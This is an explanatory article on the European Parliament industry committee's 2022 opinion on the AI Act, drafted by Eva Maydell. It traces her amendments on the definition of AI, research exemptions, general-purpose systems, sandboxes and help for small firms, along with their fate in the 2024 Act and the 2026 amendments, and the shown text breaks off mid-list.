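# The European Parliament industry committee's 2022 opinion on the AI Act, drafted by Eva Maydell

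## How the committee wrote its opinion and who voted for it

In June 2022 the European Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) adopted an opinion on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), drafted it. The opinion consists of 83 amendments to the bill that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in 2021.

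Parliament gives each bill to one lead committee, or sometimes two, and other committees whose field the bill touches can give advice by sending an opinion with proposed amendments. ITRE opens its opinion by asking the lead committees "to take into account" what follows, though in most cases lead committees are free to ignore an opinion.

The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021, according to Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022). The proposal takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for AI that could do more harm. It bans some practices, including systems that subliminally manipulate people in ways likely to injure them. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants and safety components in power and water networks, are allowed only if they meet requirements for data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity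 and the like. The main duty for deep fakes is to tell people that the content is artificial. Most other AI is subject only to voluntary codes of conduct.

Parliament's lead committees on the AI Act, for the internal market (IMCO) and for civil liberties (LIBE), adopted their joint report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, Agence Europe reported. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) contains the amendments that the full Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 as its mandate for negotiating with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a last round of more than 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Act became law in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, three years after it was proposed.

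Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a second bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify and delay parts of the Act (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026) and reached a provisional deal with the Council on 7 May. Under that deal, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products (IAPP, *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*). Parliament completed its first reading in its session of 15 to 18 June 2026.

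### The fight over who should lead

Parliament lost most of 2021 to an argument about which committee should handle the bill. In October, six months after the proposal, negotiations had still not begun because several committees objected to IMCO leading alone, as Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported. The chairs of the political groups settled the matter on 1 December by splitting the lead between IMCO and LIBE. (The same quarrel broke out over the Omnibus in 2025 and ended the same way, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*.)

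The dispute ended with ITRE as an associated committee, a status that Parliament announced on 16 December 2021. Under Rule 57 of Parliament's rules of procedure at the time, this gave ITRE more power than an ordinary right to give an opinion. The committees divided the bill among themselves, and the associated committee had sole responsibility for some articles. As the rule is generally understood, the lead committee must accept the associated committee's amendments to those articles without a vote. It can still vote down amendments to articles for which the committees share responsibility.

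Taylor Wessing's *KI-VO* (2023), a law firm's table of the committees' powers, lists only two articles as ITRE's exclusive competence: Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 55, on help for small companies. The legal affairs committee had four, on user information, human oversight, transparency duties and codes of conduct. The culture committee took part in deciding which systems count as high-risk. Maydell described the definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), as a shared competence. The other articles that ITRE amended in June, on data, technical standards and regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for testing AI before it goes on sale), were presumably shared as well.

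ITRE was an associated committee, a status marked by an asterisk on the cover of its opinion. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 30 juni 2022* (2022), the minutes of the lead committees' meeting that day, puts the same asterisk beside ITRE, legal affairs and culture, but not beside the environment and transport committees. In March 2022, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) had credited the legal affairs committee with exclusive powers but listed ITRE incorrectly as merely co-advisory.

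### From draft to vote

The political groups customarily divide such files among themselves, and this one went to the EPP. Maydell's selection was public by 17 December 2021, when Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) quoted her tweet, "We are crossing the Rubicon". On 11 January 2022, ITRE formally appointed her rapporteur, the member who writes the text and steers it through the committee. She had a draft ready on 3 March.

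That text, the European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), contains 126 amendments and a short statement of four aims:

- more support for innovation, above all regulatory sandboxes, with start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in mind;
- an internationally recognised definition of AI, together with "high but realistic" standards for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and data;
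- wider use of AI by industry, through public trust and a clearer split of responsibility along the value chain;
- a law that could keep up with changes in technology and with the green transition.

Maydell wrote that the draft dealt mainly with ITRE's competences "but also broader issues", though much of the broader material did not last.

The industry committee debated Maydell's draft on 21 March 2022, the same day that the internal market and civil liberties committees were hearing experts on the bill. Other members' amendments are dated 31 March and numbered from 127, continuing the numbering of the amendments in her draft. The committee voted on 14 June.

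### What went out and what came in

The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), as adopted, has 43 fewer amendments than the draft. Eight of the draft's amendments only deleted a list of product laws, one line at a time, so this figure slightly overstates the cut. The committee still dropped a good deal of substance. None of the proposals below has a counterpart in the adopted text.

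| Subject | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Maydell's draft, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment software | High-risk, including tools that advertise vacancies | High-risk only if recruitment is its sole purpose; advertising struck out |
| Software that allocates tasks to workers | High-risk | Removed from the list |
| Safety components in utilities and road traffic | High-risk | High-risk only if failure might imminently threaten supply |
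| Regulators' access to training data | Full access | Only on a justified, proportionate request, and only to what is strictly necessary |
| Regulators' access to source code | On a reasoned request, where necessary | Only after other routes had failed or proved insufficient |
| Fines for breaking the data rules | Same tier as banned practices | Lower tier: up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
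| Incomplete information from an SME | No period of grace | One month to complete it before any fine |
| SMEs' technical documentation | Every element in a fixed list | Equivalent documents, if the national authority agrees |

Maydell gave reasons for several of these. On fines, she argued that a failure of data governance is less serious than a banned practice. On recruitment, she wrote that screening CVs against generic requirements carries less risk than letting a machine decide whom to hire or fire. But the amendment kept "screening or filtering applications" on the high-risk list and removed only the advertising of vacancies, so the tools she had called less risky would mostly have stayed on the list.

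The committee also dropped two of the draft's larger ideas, an exemption for general-purpose AI systems and a new European authority for benchmarking. The adopted opinion's opening statement still announces the benchmarking authority, although the amendments no longer create one.

Other amendments would make the Act stricter. ITRE widened the definition of a "serious incident", which providers must report, to include serious damage to fundamental rights and breaches of the laws that protect them. It added risks to democracy and the environment to those that must halt testing in a sandbox if nobody can reduce them. It also asked that AI systems use less energy. Under another amendment, a high-risk system built or tested outside the EU could enter the market only with proof that it met EU obligations at every stage.

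Amendment 69 is the most surprising of the new duties, because Maydell's draft had gone nearly the opposite way. The Commission wanted a public database in which providers, the companies that develop and market a system, would register their high-risk systems. ITRE proposed that users register too. Before using a listed high-risk system, an organisation would have to register each high-risk use separately. Maydell's draft, as worded, turned the high-risk database into one for general-purpose systems, but kept the article requiring providers of high-risk systems to register there. The inconsistency may have been a drafting error.

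The requirement for users to register survived, but it applied to fewer of them. The June 2023 mandate limited it to public bodies and the large online platforms that EU law designates as gatekeepers, and let other users register voluntarily. Article 49 of the Act then dropped the platforms, so the requirement covers only deployers (the Act's word for users) that are public authorities or EU bodies, or that act on their behalf. A private employer that uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants does not have to register that use. ITRE had asked for much more, and the similarity between its amendment and the two later versions does not show that either came from it.

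### Competence or compromise?

The changes between March and June may have come about because ITRE dropped whatever lay outside its powers, or because Maydell gave up proposals to win over other groups.

The division of responsibilities between committees accounts for most of the deletions. The adopted opinion omits about two dozen articles that the draft had amended, and the omissions closely follow that division. The draft amended three of the four articles assigned to the legal affairs committee (human oversight, transparency and codes of conduct), and the adopted opinion amends none of the four. Some of the deleted amendments were uncontroversial, or even stricter than the Commission's text. Maydell had wanted labels on deep fakes to be clear and explicit, and human oversight to be assigned to people with the right training and authority. She would have had no reason to drop those amendments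 to win votes from the left.

Members sought opposing changes on employment. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri was the Socialists' shadow rapporteur, the member who followed the file and negotiated on the group's behalf. According to Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, she wanted trade unions to have access to the documentation of any AI system used at a workplace, and suggested a separate EU directive on AI at work. Neither union access nor Maydell's narrower high-risk list for employment made it into the adopted opinion, which does not deal with that list at all. The omission looks more like a limit on the committee's jurisdiction than a compromise between members.

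The limits of ITRE's competence cannot explain the additions, however, or the changes in areas ITRE controlled. The benchmarking authority fell under Article 15, where ITRE had exclusive competence, yet it was reduced to non-binding guidance. Other members' amendments are more informative about these changes.

Kumpula-Natri's proposal on climate contains, almost word for word, the sentence about designing AI sustainably in ITRE's first amendment. She also asked for "specific attention to women, vulnerable groups and children" in the choice of data, a phrase that appears in the adopted text. Parltrack's *211 Amendments of Adriana MALDONADO LÓPEZ related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists proposals by another Socialist that also overlap with the opinion, including references to AI literacy, "ethically justified" safeguards and "socially responsible and environmentally sustainable" AI. Maldonado López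 wanted serious incidents to cover harm to fundamental rights and to democracy, but ITRE included only fundamental rights. Members often sign amendments together, so the wording may not be hers or Kumpula-Natri's alone. Still, the overlap is too frequent for chance, and it is consistent with Maydell having accommodated the Socialists.

Maydell gave the Socialists less than they asked for. Much of the language she borrowed from them is in recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no duties by themselves. The opinion did not include their bigger demands. One would have made codes of conduct mandatory for all AI, and another would have extended the ban on manipulation to systems that have a harmful effect, whatever their makers intended.

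Maydell had less to settle with the liberal Renew group. Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that Beer, Renew's shadow rapporteur, proposed the same definition of AI as Maydell's draft. Her influence on the opinion was technical. ITRE accepted her proposal to add "assessment" data to the training, validation and testing data that the bill already regulated. She also wanted the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to define the appropriate level of security, but the adopted opinion gives the agency a vaguer role alongside the planned European AI Board. She submitted her most far-reaching ideas, such as a complete ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, to IMCO and LIBE instead.

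### The vote and the reaction

ITRE adopted the opinion by 61 votes to 2, with no abstentions. The EPP cast 20 of the votes in favour, the Socialists 13, Renew 10, the Greens 9, the conservative ECR group five and the far-right ID group two. Clara Ponsatí Obiols, who belonged to no group, also voted in favour. In the Left group, Elena Kountoura voted in favour and Marc Botenga and Marisa Matias voted against. The opinion gives no reasons for the two votes against. Neither Kumpula-Natri nor Beer appears on the roll call.

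A majority that day required 32 votes. The EPP and Renew together had 30, and the five ECR members would have been enough to make up the difference, so Maydell did not strictly need the Socialists or the Greens. The text includes their wording anyway, perhaps because an opinion from one side of the house would have carried less weight with the lead committees, whose rapporteurs were a Socialist, Brando Benifei, and a liberal, Dragoș Tudorache. The opinion also did not cover police use of AI or fines, which made it easier for nine Greens and two members of ID to vote for the same document.

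ITRE seems to have had little say at the next stage. When IMCO and LIBE met on 30 June to consider amendments, members spoke for the legal affairs and culture committees, but the minutes list no speaker for ITRE.

Early press criticism came on 9 March 2022, when Table.Media's *AI* (2022) reported on the draft under the headline "ITRE rapporteur wants to weaken requirements". The headline fairly describes the proposals in the table above, but it fits the June text less well, since that text omitted those proposals and its amendment 69 added a burden that the Commission never proposed. The June text still loosened some requirements, chiefly on data. Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell’s opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022) reported that the new data requirements "are considered to be" more realistic, without endorsing that view.

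Maydell defended the adopted opinion soon after the vote, at a panel described in The Parliament Magazine's *Striking the right balance on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The setting was sympathetic, since the panel met at the Microsoft Centre, a Microsoft director welcomed the opinion, and the magazine publisher's content studio produced the account. Maydell said that AI is "too important to be left unregulated" but that regulating it well matters even more. She thought the public debate had focused on facial recognition, which she put at 5% of the story, and she wanted to talk about the other 95%. She said her opinion concentrated on the EU's exclusive or shared competences, and she pointed to its help for SMEs and start-ups and its exemption for research. She also asked negotiators to keep in mind the "power struggle" between democracies and autocracies.

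## The definition of AI, the research exemption and general-purpose systems

The AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system, so changing that definition changes what every other rule covers. ITRE rewrote the definition and exempted some research. Maydell's draft would also have exempted the makers of general-purpose AI from almost all of the Act.

### The definition of an AI system

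The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that produces outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, for objectives that people set, and that its developers built using at least one technique listed in Annex I. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods such as expert systems, and a third group of statistical, search and optimisation methods, which includes a good deal of ordinary data analysis. The Commission could update the list without a new law.

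Maydell wanted to use the definition of AI adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The definition also says that AI systems vary in their autonomy, and it does not list specific techniques.

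She gave her reasons in notes published with the draft. The OECD had negotiated its definition at length with governments and other interested parties, and she thought the EU could not set a global standard while alienating the allies who had helped write that definition. She also argued that businesses should not have to work with one definition inside the EU and another outside it, and that a shared definition would make it easier to agree on international technical standards. She considered the OECD's wording narrower than the Commission's, and so less likely to cover software that is not really AI.

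The last reason is doubtful. A thermostat is a machine that decides when to turn the heating on or off, for a goal that a person chose, and it changes a real environment. The Commission's text would probably have excluded it, because a fixed if-then rule is hardly one of the techniques in Annex I. The draft's definition does not clearly exclude it, because under that definition AI systems "can be" autonomous and "can be" built with those techniques, but need not be.

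The committee partly fixed this in June. Amendment 20 made autonomy part of the main definition. Amendment 21, which was already in the draft in nearly the same form, describes an autonomous system as one that uses pre-determined objectives "without being limited to such instructions". A thermostat does nothing beyond its instructions, so it would fall outside the definition. Amendment 20 also restored "content", which the draft had removed to match the OECD's definition, to the list of outputs. Without that word, someone could have argued that a program for writing text or drawing pictures was not AI.

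| Text | Core of the definition | List of techniques | Logistic regression for loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives | None | Covered |
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | Software that generates outputs for human-defined objectives | Annex I, as a condition | Covered |
| Maydell's draft, March 2022 | Almost the same as the OECD's | Annex I, as a possibility | Covered |
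| Adopted opinion, June 2022 | Adds content, and defines autonomy | Not in the definition, but Annex I remains | Probably covered |
| Mandate, June 2023 | Generates outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives" | None | Probably covered |
| OECD, November 2023 | Infers from its input how to generate outputs, including content | None | Probably covered |
| Article 3(1) of the Act, 2024 | Almost the same as the OECD's revised text | None | Disputable |

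The change from "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit" objectives closed a gap in the earlier texts. A chatbot, for example, learns much of its behaviour from its training data rather than from goals that someone has written down.

Maydell had anticipated that the OECD might revise its definition, and she asked Parliament and the Council to take account of any change made during their negotiations. The OECD revised it in November 2023, a month before the final deal, and the Act follows the revised text closely. She wanted this result, but it is weak evidence of ITRE's influence because other negotiators were also following the OECD's work.

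#### What became of Annex I

Amendment 20 removes the reference to Annex I from the definition, but other parts of the published opinion still depend on that reference. Under amendment 3, a list of techniques should still complement the definition. Amendments 33 and 34 let the Commission keep updating the list after hearing from technical experts and developers. Amendment 82 changes one entry from "statistical approaches" to "statistical approaches to learning and inference".

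This would have left the Act with a list that had no clear legal effect, though a court might have treated it as a set of examples. The draft contained very similar amendments, but its definition still mentioned the annex, so the committee probably changed the definition without rechecking the rest. The mandate deleted Annex I a year later.

#### A bank's loan model

Suppose a bank uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to decide who gets a loan. The model multiplies each figure about an applicant (income, debts, missed payments) by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. A computer works out the weights from records of past loans. Banks have used models like this for decades.

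The bank's model is clearly AI under the Commission's 2021 text, because it uses a statistical approach to produce predictions. The draft's edit to Annex I would not have changed that, since the model learns its weights from data. Its status under Amendment 21 is slightly more arguable, because once the bank has the weights, the model only applies a formula. But nobody wrote those weights as instructions, so the model would probably still have counted as AI.

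Article 3(1) of the Act defines AI by whether a system "infers" how to generate its outputs. Recital 12 counts machine learning as inference and excludes software that merely executes rules written by people, so the loan model appears to be AI on that wording. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) suggest it is not, because they exclude systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission accepts that such models can infer but thinks they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this.

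The passage is badly drafted and could mean either that regression models are not AI or only that software for speeding up regression is not AI. The Commission's reference to long use supports the broader reading. So does a later passage that excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, although its examples, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, are much simpler than a loan model. But the guidelines also give a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an example of AI, and such a filter can be built with logistic regression.

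A bank would be unwise to rely on the exclusion. The Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so whether the exclusion applies determines whether the bank must meet all of the high-risk requirements or none of them. Wrongly refusing an applicant does the same harm even if the model's mathematics is simple.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. The Commission published a draft on 6 February 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025), and issued the final version that July. It expects to revise the guidelines as new cases arise, according to its *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows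 that the definition has not changed since 2024.

### The research exemptions

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no express exemption for research. Maydell's draft added one, even though she thought the Act would apply only once a system reached the market. She argued that an explicit exemption would make the law clearer and protect academic freedom, including for people who study how AI could be dangerous.

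The adopted opinion contains two research exemptions. Amendment 18 covers research as an activity, as long as it does not "lead to or entail" putting a system on the market or into service. The committee added that the research must not violate the fundamental rights of the people it affects. Amendment 19, which has no counterpart in the draft, covers systems that their makers develop and put into service only for scientific research. A laboratory could therefore use such a system for years, for example to analyse brain scans, without coming under the Act. But the research had to be "in the general interest of the Union", which the opinion does not define, and a company's private research might well not have qualified.

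Amendment 22 would also have helped researchers. Under the Commission's text, anyone who developed a system "with a view to" marketing it was a provider. ITRE wanted to treat as providers only those who marketed a system or put it into service, and the Act does the same.

Parliament's mandate exempted research, testing and development before a system reached the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It also let the Commission adopt further rules to prevent abuse of the exemption. It had no provision like amendment 19. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 included one, in words very close to Article 2(6) of the final Act, so the similarity between amendment 19 and the Act does not show that ITRE was the source.

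The Act has both kinds of exemption. Article 2(6) covers AI systems and models that exist solely for "scientific research and development", and it does not require a benefit to the EU. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not real-world testing. The 2026 amendments did not change either paragraph.

#### From a university to a hospital

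Amendment 18 would have exempted research such as a university team training a model to find lung tumours in archived X-rays and publishing the results. Article 2(8) does exempt such work.

The team then tries the model on current patients at a nearby hospital, where doctors see its results. Under amendment 18 the trial would have stayed exempt unless it amounted to putting the system into service. The condition about fundamental rights would have been the AI Act's only protection for the patients, although medical law would also have applied. Under Article 2(8) the trial is not exempt. Article 60 sets out a procedure for real-world tests, but at first it covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the procedure to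 products such as medical devices. The regulation also lets member states allow road and air tests, among others, under their own frameworks.

The team might claim that Article 2(6) covers the trial instead, because only the exemption in Article 2(8) excludes real-world tests. That argument could work for a pure experiment, but it would fail if the team already planned to offer the model for patient care, since research would then not be the model's sole purpose.

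Finally, the hospital adopts the model for routine diagnosis. The Act treats supplying a system to a deployer for first use as putting it into service, and the university is a provider even if it charges nothing. Neither exemption applies any longer, so the university has a provider's duties. If the hospital's own engineers built a tool from the published research, the hospital would be the provider. Such a tool is usually high-risk because medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, so it will come under the delayed high-risk rules for products.

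Under ITRE's wording, once the hospital adopted the model, the early work on archived X-rays would have counted as research that did "lead to" a system in service, and so would arguably never have been exempt. The Act avoids this problem by exempting whatever happens "prior to" adoption.

### General-purpose systems and Article 28a

Much of the Act depends on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider intends. This works well for software that screens job applicants, but less well for a language model that can screen applicants, translate contracts or write poems, depending on what a customer asks for.

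Maydell's draft declared that general-purpose AI systems had no intended purpose. It defined them as customisable software with broadly useful functions, such as speech recognition, video generation, question answering and translation. Under a new Article 28a, selling such a system would not by itself have brought it under the Act, whether or not it was open source. Anyone who gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product that had one, would have become the provider, even without modifying the system.

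A start-up that turned a large company's language model into a recruitment tool would therefore have had to meet the high-risk requirements itself. The company would have had to register the model in an EU database, which Maydell thought would allow public oversight. This duty is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which otherwise placed such systems outside the law. In the draft, Maydell also proposed that the voluntary codes of conduct include provisions on general-purpose AI.

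The company's other duty is less clear, because the article and Maydell's note on it conflict. The article says providers of general-purpose systems "shall work with users of their products" and supply technical expertise, so that those users can meet "certain requirements" of the Act. In her note, Maydell wrote that she "does not go as far as to mandate such an exchange" and preferred to leave it to the market. If the article had become law, a court would have given far more weight to "shall" than to an explanatory note outside the Act. The duty would still have been narrow. It covered only technical design before anyone chose a purpose for the system, and it had to respect trade secrets and "current market indicators", a phrase whose meaning is unclear.

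Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, had already circulated a compromise text with a very similar article in November 2021. That text lacked the duties to register and to help customers that were in Maydell's draft.

Maydell's main argument was that a company cannot fully assess a system's risks, choose suitable data or arrange human oversight without knowing what the system is for. She also feared that early regulation would stifle an immature industry in which European firms still hoped to compete. These are fair points, and the high-risk requirements do fit general-purpose models poorly.

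But the start-up in the example would often have been unable to comply. It did not choose the training data, may not be allowed to see it, and cannot repair a bias or security flaw inside someone else's model. Maydell saw this problem and wanted to keep the burden from falling "solely on SMEs and start-ups", but her remedy was the cooperation duty that she described as optional. Some risks also do not depend on the customer's purpose. A flaw in one widely used model can affect hundreds of products, and the draft did not require the model's maker to look for it.

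#### Later rules on general-purpose models

The adopted opinion left out Article 28a along with the other material outside ITRE's powers. Parliament then took the opposite approach, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made general-purpose AI a political issue. Its June 2023 mandate put duties on the makers of "foundation models" (large models, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks). Before release, they would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources, test the model, document it and register it in the EU database. Makers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Only the registration duty resembles Maydell's proposal.

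The Act keeps the principle but changes the duties. Providers of general-purpose AI models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and notify the Commission. However, the Act has no general register of general-purpose models like the one Maydell wanted.

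These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The 2026 amendments do not suspend or delay them, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms. The amendments make the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. They also remove the Commission's power to give a code of practice for general-purpose models general legal force, but the Commission still judges whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on a code it finds adequate.

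Article 25 of the Act has a similar rule to the draft's on who becomes the provider: a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. Unlike the draft, Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing where relevant. These requirements don't apply if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, though it would still have to provide the separate documentation that the Act requires for the underlying model.

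## Regulatory sandboxes and help for small companies

Maydell thought the Commission's bill placed many demands on small companies and gave them too little in return. Her main remedy was supervised testing in regulatory sandboxes. ITRE also used its exclusive powers over Article 55 to rewrite the rules on help for small companies.

### Inside a sandbox

Suppose a six-person company has written software that marks school essays. The software counts as high-risk because it assesses what pupils have learned, and nobody at the company knows how accurate it must be or how to check it for bias.

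The company applies to a sandbox, usually one run by a national authority. Under Article 58 of the Act it should get an answer within three months, and as an SME it normally pays nothing. It then agrees a plan with the authority that sets out what to test, for how long and with what safeguards. The company might start by running the software on old essays and comparing its marks with the teachers'. Later it might try the software in a few classrooms, still under supervision. Throughout, the authority explains what the law requires and helps look for risks.

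If the software gives lower marks to children who learned the language late, the company has to deal with the problem. If it can't, the authority can suspend the tests temporarily or permanently. The Commission's 2021 text had a stricter rule, which ITRE kept. The company had to reduce any significant risk immediately, or stop development and testing until it did. The company also remains liable for any harm its experiments cause to others.

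At the end, the authority writes a report on the tests. Other regulators, and the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems, must take it "positively into account". The report may speed up an approval but does not replace it. Parliament's mandate would have gone further, giving a system that met the requirements in the sandbox a legal presumption of compliance on whatever the authority had assessed there.

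The other main benefit is protection from fines. Under the Act's sandbox rules, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 6*, regulators cannot fine a company that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection also covers other laws, such as data protection law, if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the system and gave guidance.

The Commission's proposal did not give sandbox participants immunity from fines. It only included a recital under which data protection authorities should consider a participant's conduct when deciding on a fine. Neither Maydell's draft nor ITRE's adopted opinion went further. For a small company nervous about showing a regulator an unfinished product, immunity would probably be more useful than any of the services ITRE proposed.

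### National or European sandboxes

The Commission's proposal allowed but did not require member states to set up sandboxes. Maydell wanted the Commission to set them up and run the scheme centrally. In her draft opinion, she warned that separate national schemes would fragment the single market and lead to "cross-border" arbitrage, in which companies pick the country with the easiest rules.

| Text | Who sets up sandboxes | Compulsory? |
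|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | Member states, or the EU's data protection supervisor | No |
| Maydell's draft, March 2022 | The Commission, with member states or the supervisor | The Commission must set up an EU programme |
| Adopted opinion, June 2022 | Member states with the Commission, or the supervisor | Not for member states yet, but "as a next step" |
| Mandate, June 2023 | Member states; the Commission and the supervisor may add EU-level ones | At least one per country |
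| The Act, 2024 | Member states; the supervisor may add one for EU bodies | At least one per country by August 2026 |
| The Act as amended, 2026 | As in 2024, but the AI Office may add one | At least one per country by August 2027 |

The committee's June compromise left it unclear whether the national authority or the Commission would have the final say if a test went wrong. Amendments 27 and 70 gave the job of setting up sandboxes back to national authorities, "in collaboration with the Commission". Amendment 70 also described the Commission's role as "complementary". Experienced countries would build on their own expertise, and the Commission would give technical help and resources to those that asked. But the same amendment kept a sentence from the draft that put the tests under the "direct supervision and guidance of the Commission". Amendment 72 left the national authority's corrective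 powers intact, which suggests that the national authority would have had the final say.

The draft put the Commission in charge but then called its role complementary. Maydell described the arrangement as flexible because each country could decide how much help it wanted. That flexibility is hard to reconcile with her wish for a centrally run programme.

The committee added Recital 72a, in which it called for sandboxes to become mandatory once there were proper criteria for them. It also wanted research institutions and companies to help develop the conditions. Parliament's negotiating mandate made sandboxes mandatory a year later, and the Act kept the requirement. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes* gives the original deadline as 2 August 2026. Countries could meet it by sharing a sandbox or joining an existing one. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI gave them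 another year.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office run a sandbox at EU level, though a much narrower one than Maydell had in mind. It is open only to systems the AI Office supervises, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. SMEs get priority, but few train general-purpose models and hardly any own a platform of that size. If the essay company built its software on another firm's language model, it would still have to apply to a national sandbox.

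### The work programme in Annex IXa

Amendment 74 required the Commission to set up an EU sandboxing work programme, and amendment 83 described it in a new Annex IXa. The entry criteria had to be "transparent and competitive", a condition not in the draft. Before putting a system into use, participants, above all small ones, would get early registration, support with compliance research, and access to the EU's testing facilities and innovation hubs. The annex also provided for standards documents, help with certification, a social platform, contact databases and lists of investors. The committee added support for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, the environment and society.

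Later, the programme would help member states run two types of sandbox. "Physical" sandboxes would be for AI inside products, such as a delivery robot that has to be tested on a street. "Cyber" sandboxes would be for stand-alone software like the essay marker, which a company and a regulator can test together online. Maydell thought the split would make better use of money and expertise.

The annex also aimed for what it called compliance by design. The programme would support tools for measuring a system's accuracy, robustness and security during development. The essay company could then find the bias while still choosing its training data, when fixing it is cheap, rather than at the final assessment.

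The Commission was to launch the programme in phases, starting each one only after the last had succeeded, and to report every year on whether the benefits justified the costs. The annex did not define the phases or the criteria for success, and it provided no budget.

Article 58 of the Act closely follows parts of the opinion's Annex IXa. Both call for tools for "testing, benchmarking, assessing and explaining dimensions of AI systems", with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as examples. Article 58 also includes "pre-deployment services" and "value-adding services", such as help with standards documents and certification, and refers participants to the same testing facilities, innovation hubs and centres of excellence. Its wording is weaker, though, because participants are only directed to these services where relevant, while under Annex IXa they "are granted access" to them. The Act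 omits the annex's two types of sandbox, phases, social platform and lists of investors. Its entry criteria must be "transparent and fair", with no mention of competition.

Parliament's mandate contained the passage on tools almost word for word, including the references to fundamental rights, the environment and society that ITRE had added to Maydell's version. Her draft had included the passage in March 2022, a month before the lead committees' rapporteurs published their own draft report. This is some of the best textual evidence of ITRE's influence in the Act, but it is not proof, because members could submit the same wording directly to the lead committees, and those committees were probably free to reject ITRE's amendments on sandboxes.

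### Whether sandboxes help small firms

Spain was the first member state to create an AI sandbox, which it set up by decree in 2023. It chose twelve high-risk systems for the sandbox in 2025. Member states now have until August 2027 to set one up.

The better evidence on results comes from finance. Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, studied the scheme that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. They compared companies that had entered with others that entered later, so both groups had passed the same selection. Entry was associated with about 15% more capital raised and a roughly 50% higher chance of raising any.

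The effect may be smaller for AI. A financial start-up often cannot trade without a licence, and the British sandbox helped companies to get one. The essay company needs no licence, and the Act lets it assess its own compliance. A sandbox would give it advice and protection from fines, but it could enter the market without joining. Investors might still treat a place in a sandbox as a sign of quality, especially if places are scarce.

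### Help for small companies outside the sandbox

The Commission's Article 55 covered "small-scale providers", which the proposal defined as micro and small enterprises, meaning those with fewer than 50 staff. ITRE replaced the term with SMEs and start-ups, which raised the limit to 250 staff. The other changes to the article, in amendments 76 to 80, were:

- priority access to sandboxes for SMEs and start-ups "established in the Union", a restriction missing from the draft;
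- training in digital skills as well as information about the law;
- use of existing channels for advice, with new ones only where needed;
- a part for SMEs in writing technical standards;
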